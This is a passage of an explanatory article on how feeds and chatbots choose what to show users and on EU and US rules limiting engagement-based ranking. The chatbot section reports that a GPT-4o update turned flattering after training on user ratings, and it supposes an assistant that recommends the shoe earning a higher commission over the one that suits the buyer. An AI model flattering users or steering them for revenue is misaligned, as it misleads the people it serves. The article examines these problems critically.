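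Someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be. If Facebook chose the size that maximised time spent in A/B tests, it would respect users' requests only as far as this kept them on the site. The feature would serve a different objective if Facebook instead chose the size that led the most users to say their request had worked.

Other platforms also differ in how much control they give users. On X, tapping "not interested" affects only the predictions that go into the scoring formula. Bluesky lets people choose feeds built by outsiders, so they can replace the ranking rule. According to the European Commission, tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while.

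Meta's announcement does not include figures on how many people use the new controls, and few people use platforms' older ones. Typing a sentence may be easier than searching through settings, and people should be more likely to answer a question that appears right after a tap than to open a hidden menu. But both take more effort than scrolling. The company's default objective will still determine what people see if they never give an instruction.

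### Assistants that give one answer

A chatbot often gives one answer or recommends one product instead of showing a list. This removes position bias, but also useful comparisons. A company learns something about all three results when someone skips two and clicks the third, but approval of a chatbot's only answer doesn't show whether the person would have preferred another.

An OpenAI update in April 2025 shows what can go wrong when a company trains a chatbot on user approval. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering and more willing to endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was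 slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because A/B tests suggested that users liked it.

The ratings were explicit feedback, so asking people what they think doesn't always solve the problems of learning from clicks. People can sincerely approve of an answer that misleads them. A chatbot can also exploit this more precisely than a feed can, because it can write praise that a particular user will enjoy instead of choosing from existing posts.

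Advertising could create another conflict. A search page can show paid and unpaid results in separate places, but an assistant asked for one pair of running shoes may have room for only one recommendation. Suppose the assistant earns a $4 commission on shoe A, which has a 10% chance of being bought, and a $10 commission on shoe B, which has a 6% chance. If the system maximises expected income, it will recommend B, which earns an average of 60 cents per recommendation, rather than A, which earns 40 cents. A user who sees only B can't tell that A would have suited them better.

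### Legal limits on ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act already sets some rules for how online platforms rank content. Platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. The largest ones must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling users, and must assess and reduce risks to people's well-being. These duties don't prescribe what the systems should optimise, but the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has begun to challenge ranking by engagement.

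On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when someone sees hundreds of them. This is a problem for any formula that scores each video separately.

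The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. Officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to the engagement-based ranking of a major social media platform. They had analysed about 20,000 videos, internal documents and data, and said they didn't need the exact algorithm.

The table shows what the main European measures would require of the ranking itself, with their status in early November 2026.

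| Measure | Status | Requirement for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Explain the main criteria; on the largest platforms, offer a version without profiling and reduce serious risks |
| EU guidelines on protecting minors | Published as guidance | Put what minors say they want ahead of engagement signals |
| TikTok, addictive design (February) | Preliminary finding | Adapt the recommender system, along with features such as infinite scroll |
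| TikTok, minors' accounts (July) | Preliminary finding | Stop recommending minors' posts in the "For You" feed |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design (July) | Preliminary finding | Address the risks of personalised recommendations |
| TikTok, "For You" feed (November) | Preliminary finding | Rank by stated wishes instead of signals such as viewing time |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Don't rely solely on engagement signals for children |

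The companies can still contest the preliminary findings. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Meta also rejects the findings against it and points to its teen accounts, which let parents limit Instagram to 15 minutes a day (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta could exceed $12 billion.

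The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The proposal also covers AI assistants. Chatbots would need safeguards against children becoming emotionally dependent on them, according to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

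The word "solely" could let companies keep relying mostly on engagement. A feed that weights engagement at 99% and survey answers at 1% would not rely solely on engagement. The final law may be stricter, since a committee of the European Parliament has asked for a complete ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

A stricter rule would still face two difficulties. The first is that platforms would have to predict what most people want, usually from their behaviour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in the United States, has asked the Commission to explain how platforms should use such predictions. It also wants the guidelines on minors to require ranking for "long-term user value", by which it means what people want for themselves on reflection.

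The other difficulty is that a rule about signals doesn't control the launch metric. TikTok could remove viewing time from its formula but still use it to decide which changes to launch, and those decisions would gradually tune the feed to viewing time again. To prevent this, regulators would also have to examine how companies make those decisions.

Experiments can put users at risk. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Long experiments with control groups are the best way to measure slow effects, but when they test a safety measure, the control group goes without it.

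In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Without a parent's consent, a platform generally may not use data about a child to choose which posts to show them, though it can still show posts chronologically from accounts the child follows. These laws limit personalisation instead of specifying a better objective for it. As the experiments with chronological feeds showed, removing a ranking system can also remove its quality filters.

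Duffy also reports that two US juries found in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases about many of the features that the Commission criticised. Such verdicts can make a harmful design expensive, but they don't specify how a company should rank posts. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, which EU officials say covers its recommendation system in less depth than their own case does.

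Outside experts expect the European cases to be slow. Cecilia Isola, a researcher in Italy, notes that appeals in earlier cases took a year or more (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies in Australia, thinks different laws will almost inevitably produce different versions of the same platform, and sees TikTok's separate American version as an early example. Isola is less sure that Europe will get its own version, because US states have also taken TikTok to court over addictive design.
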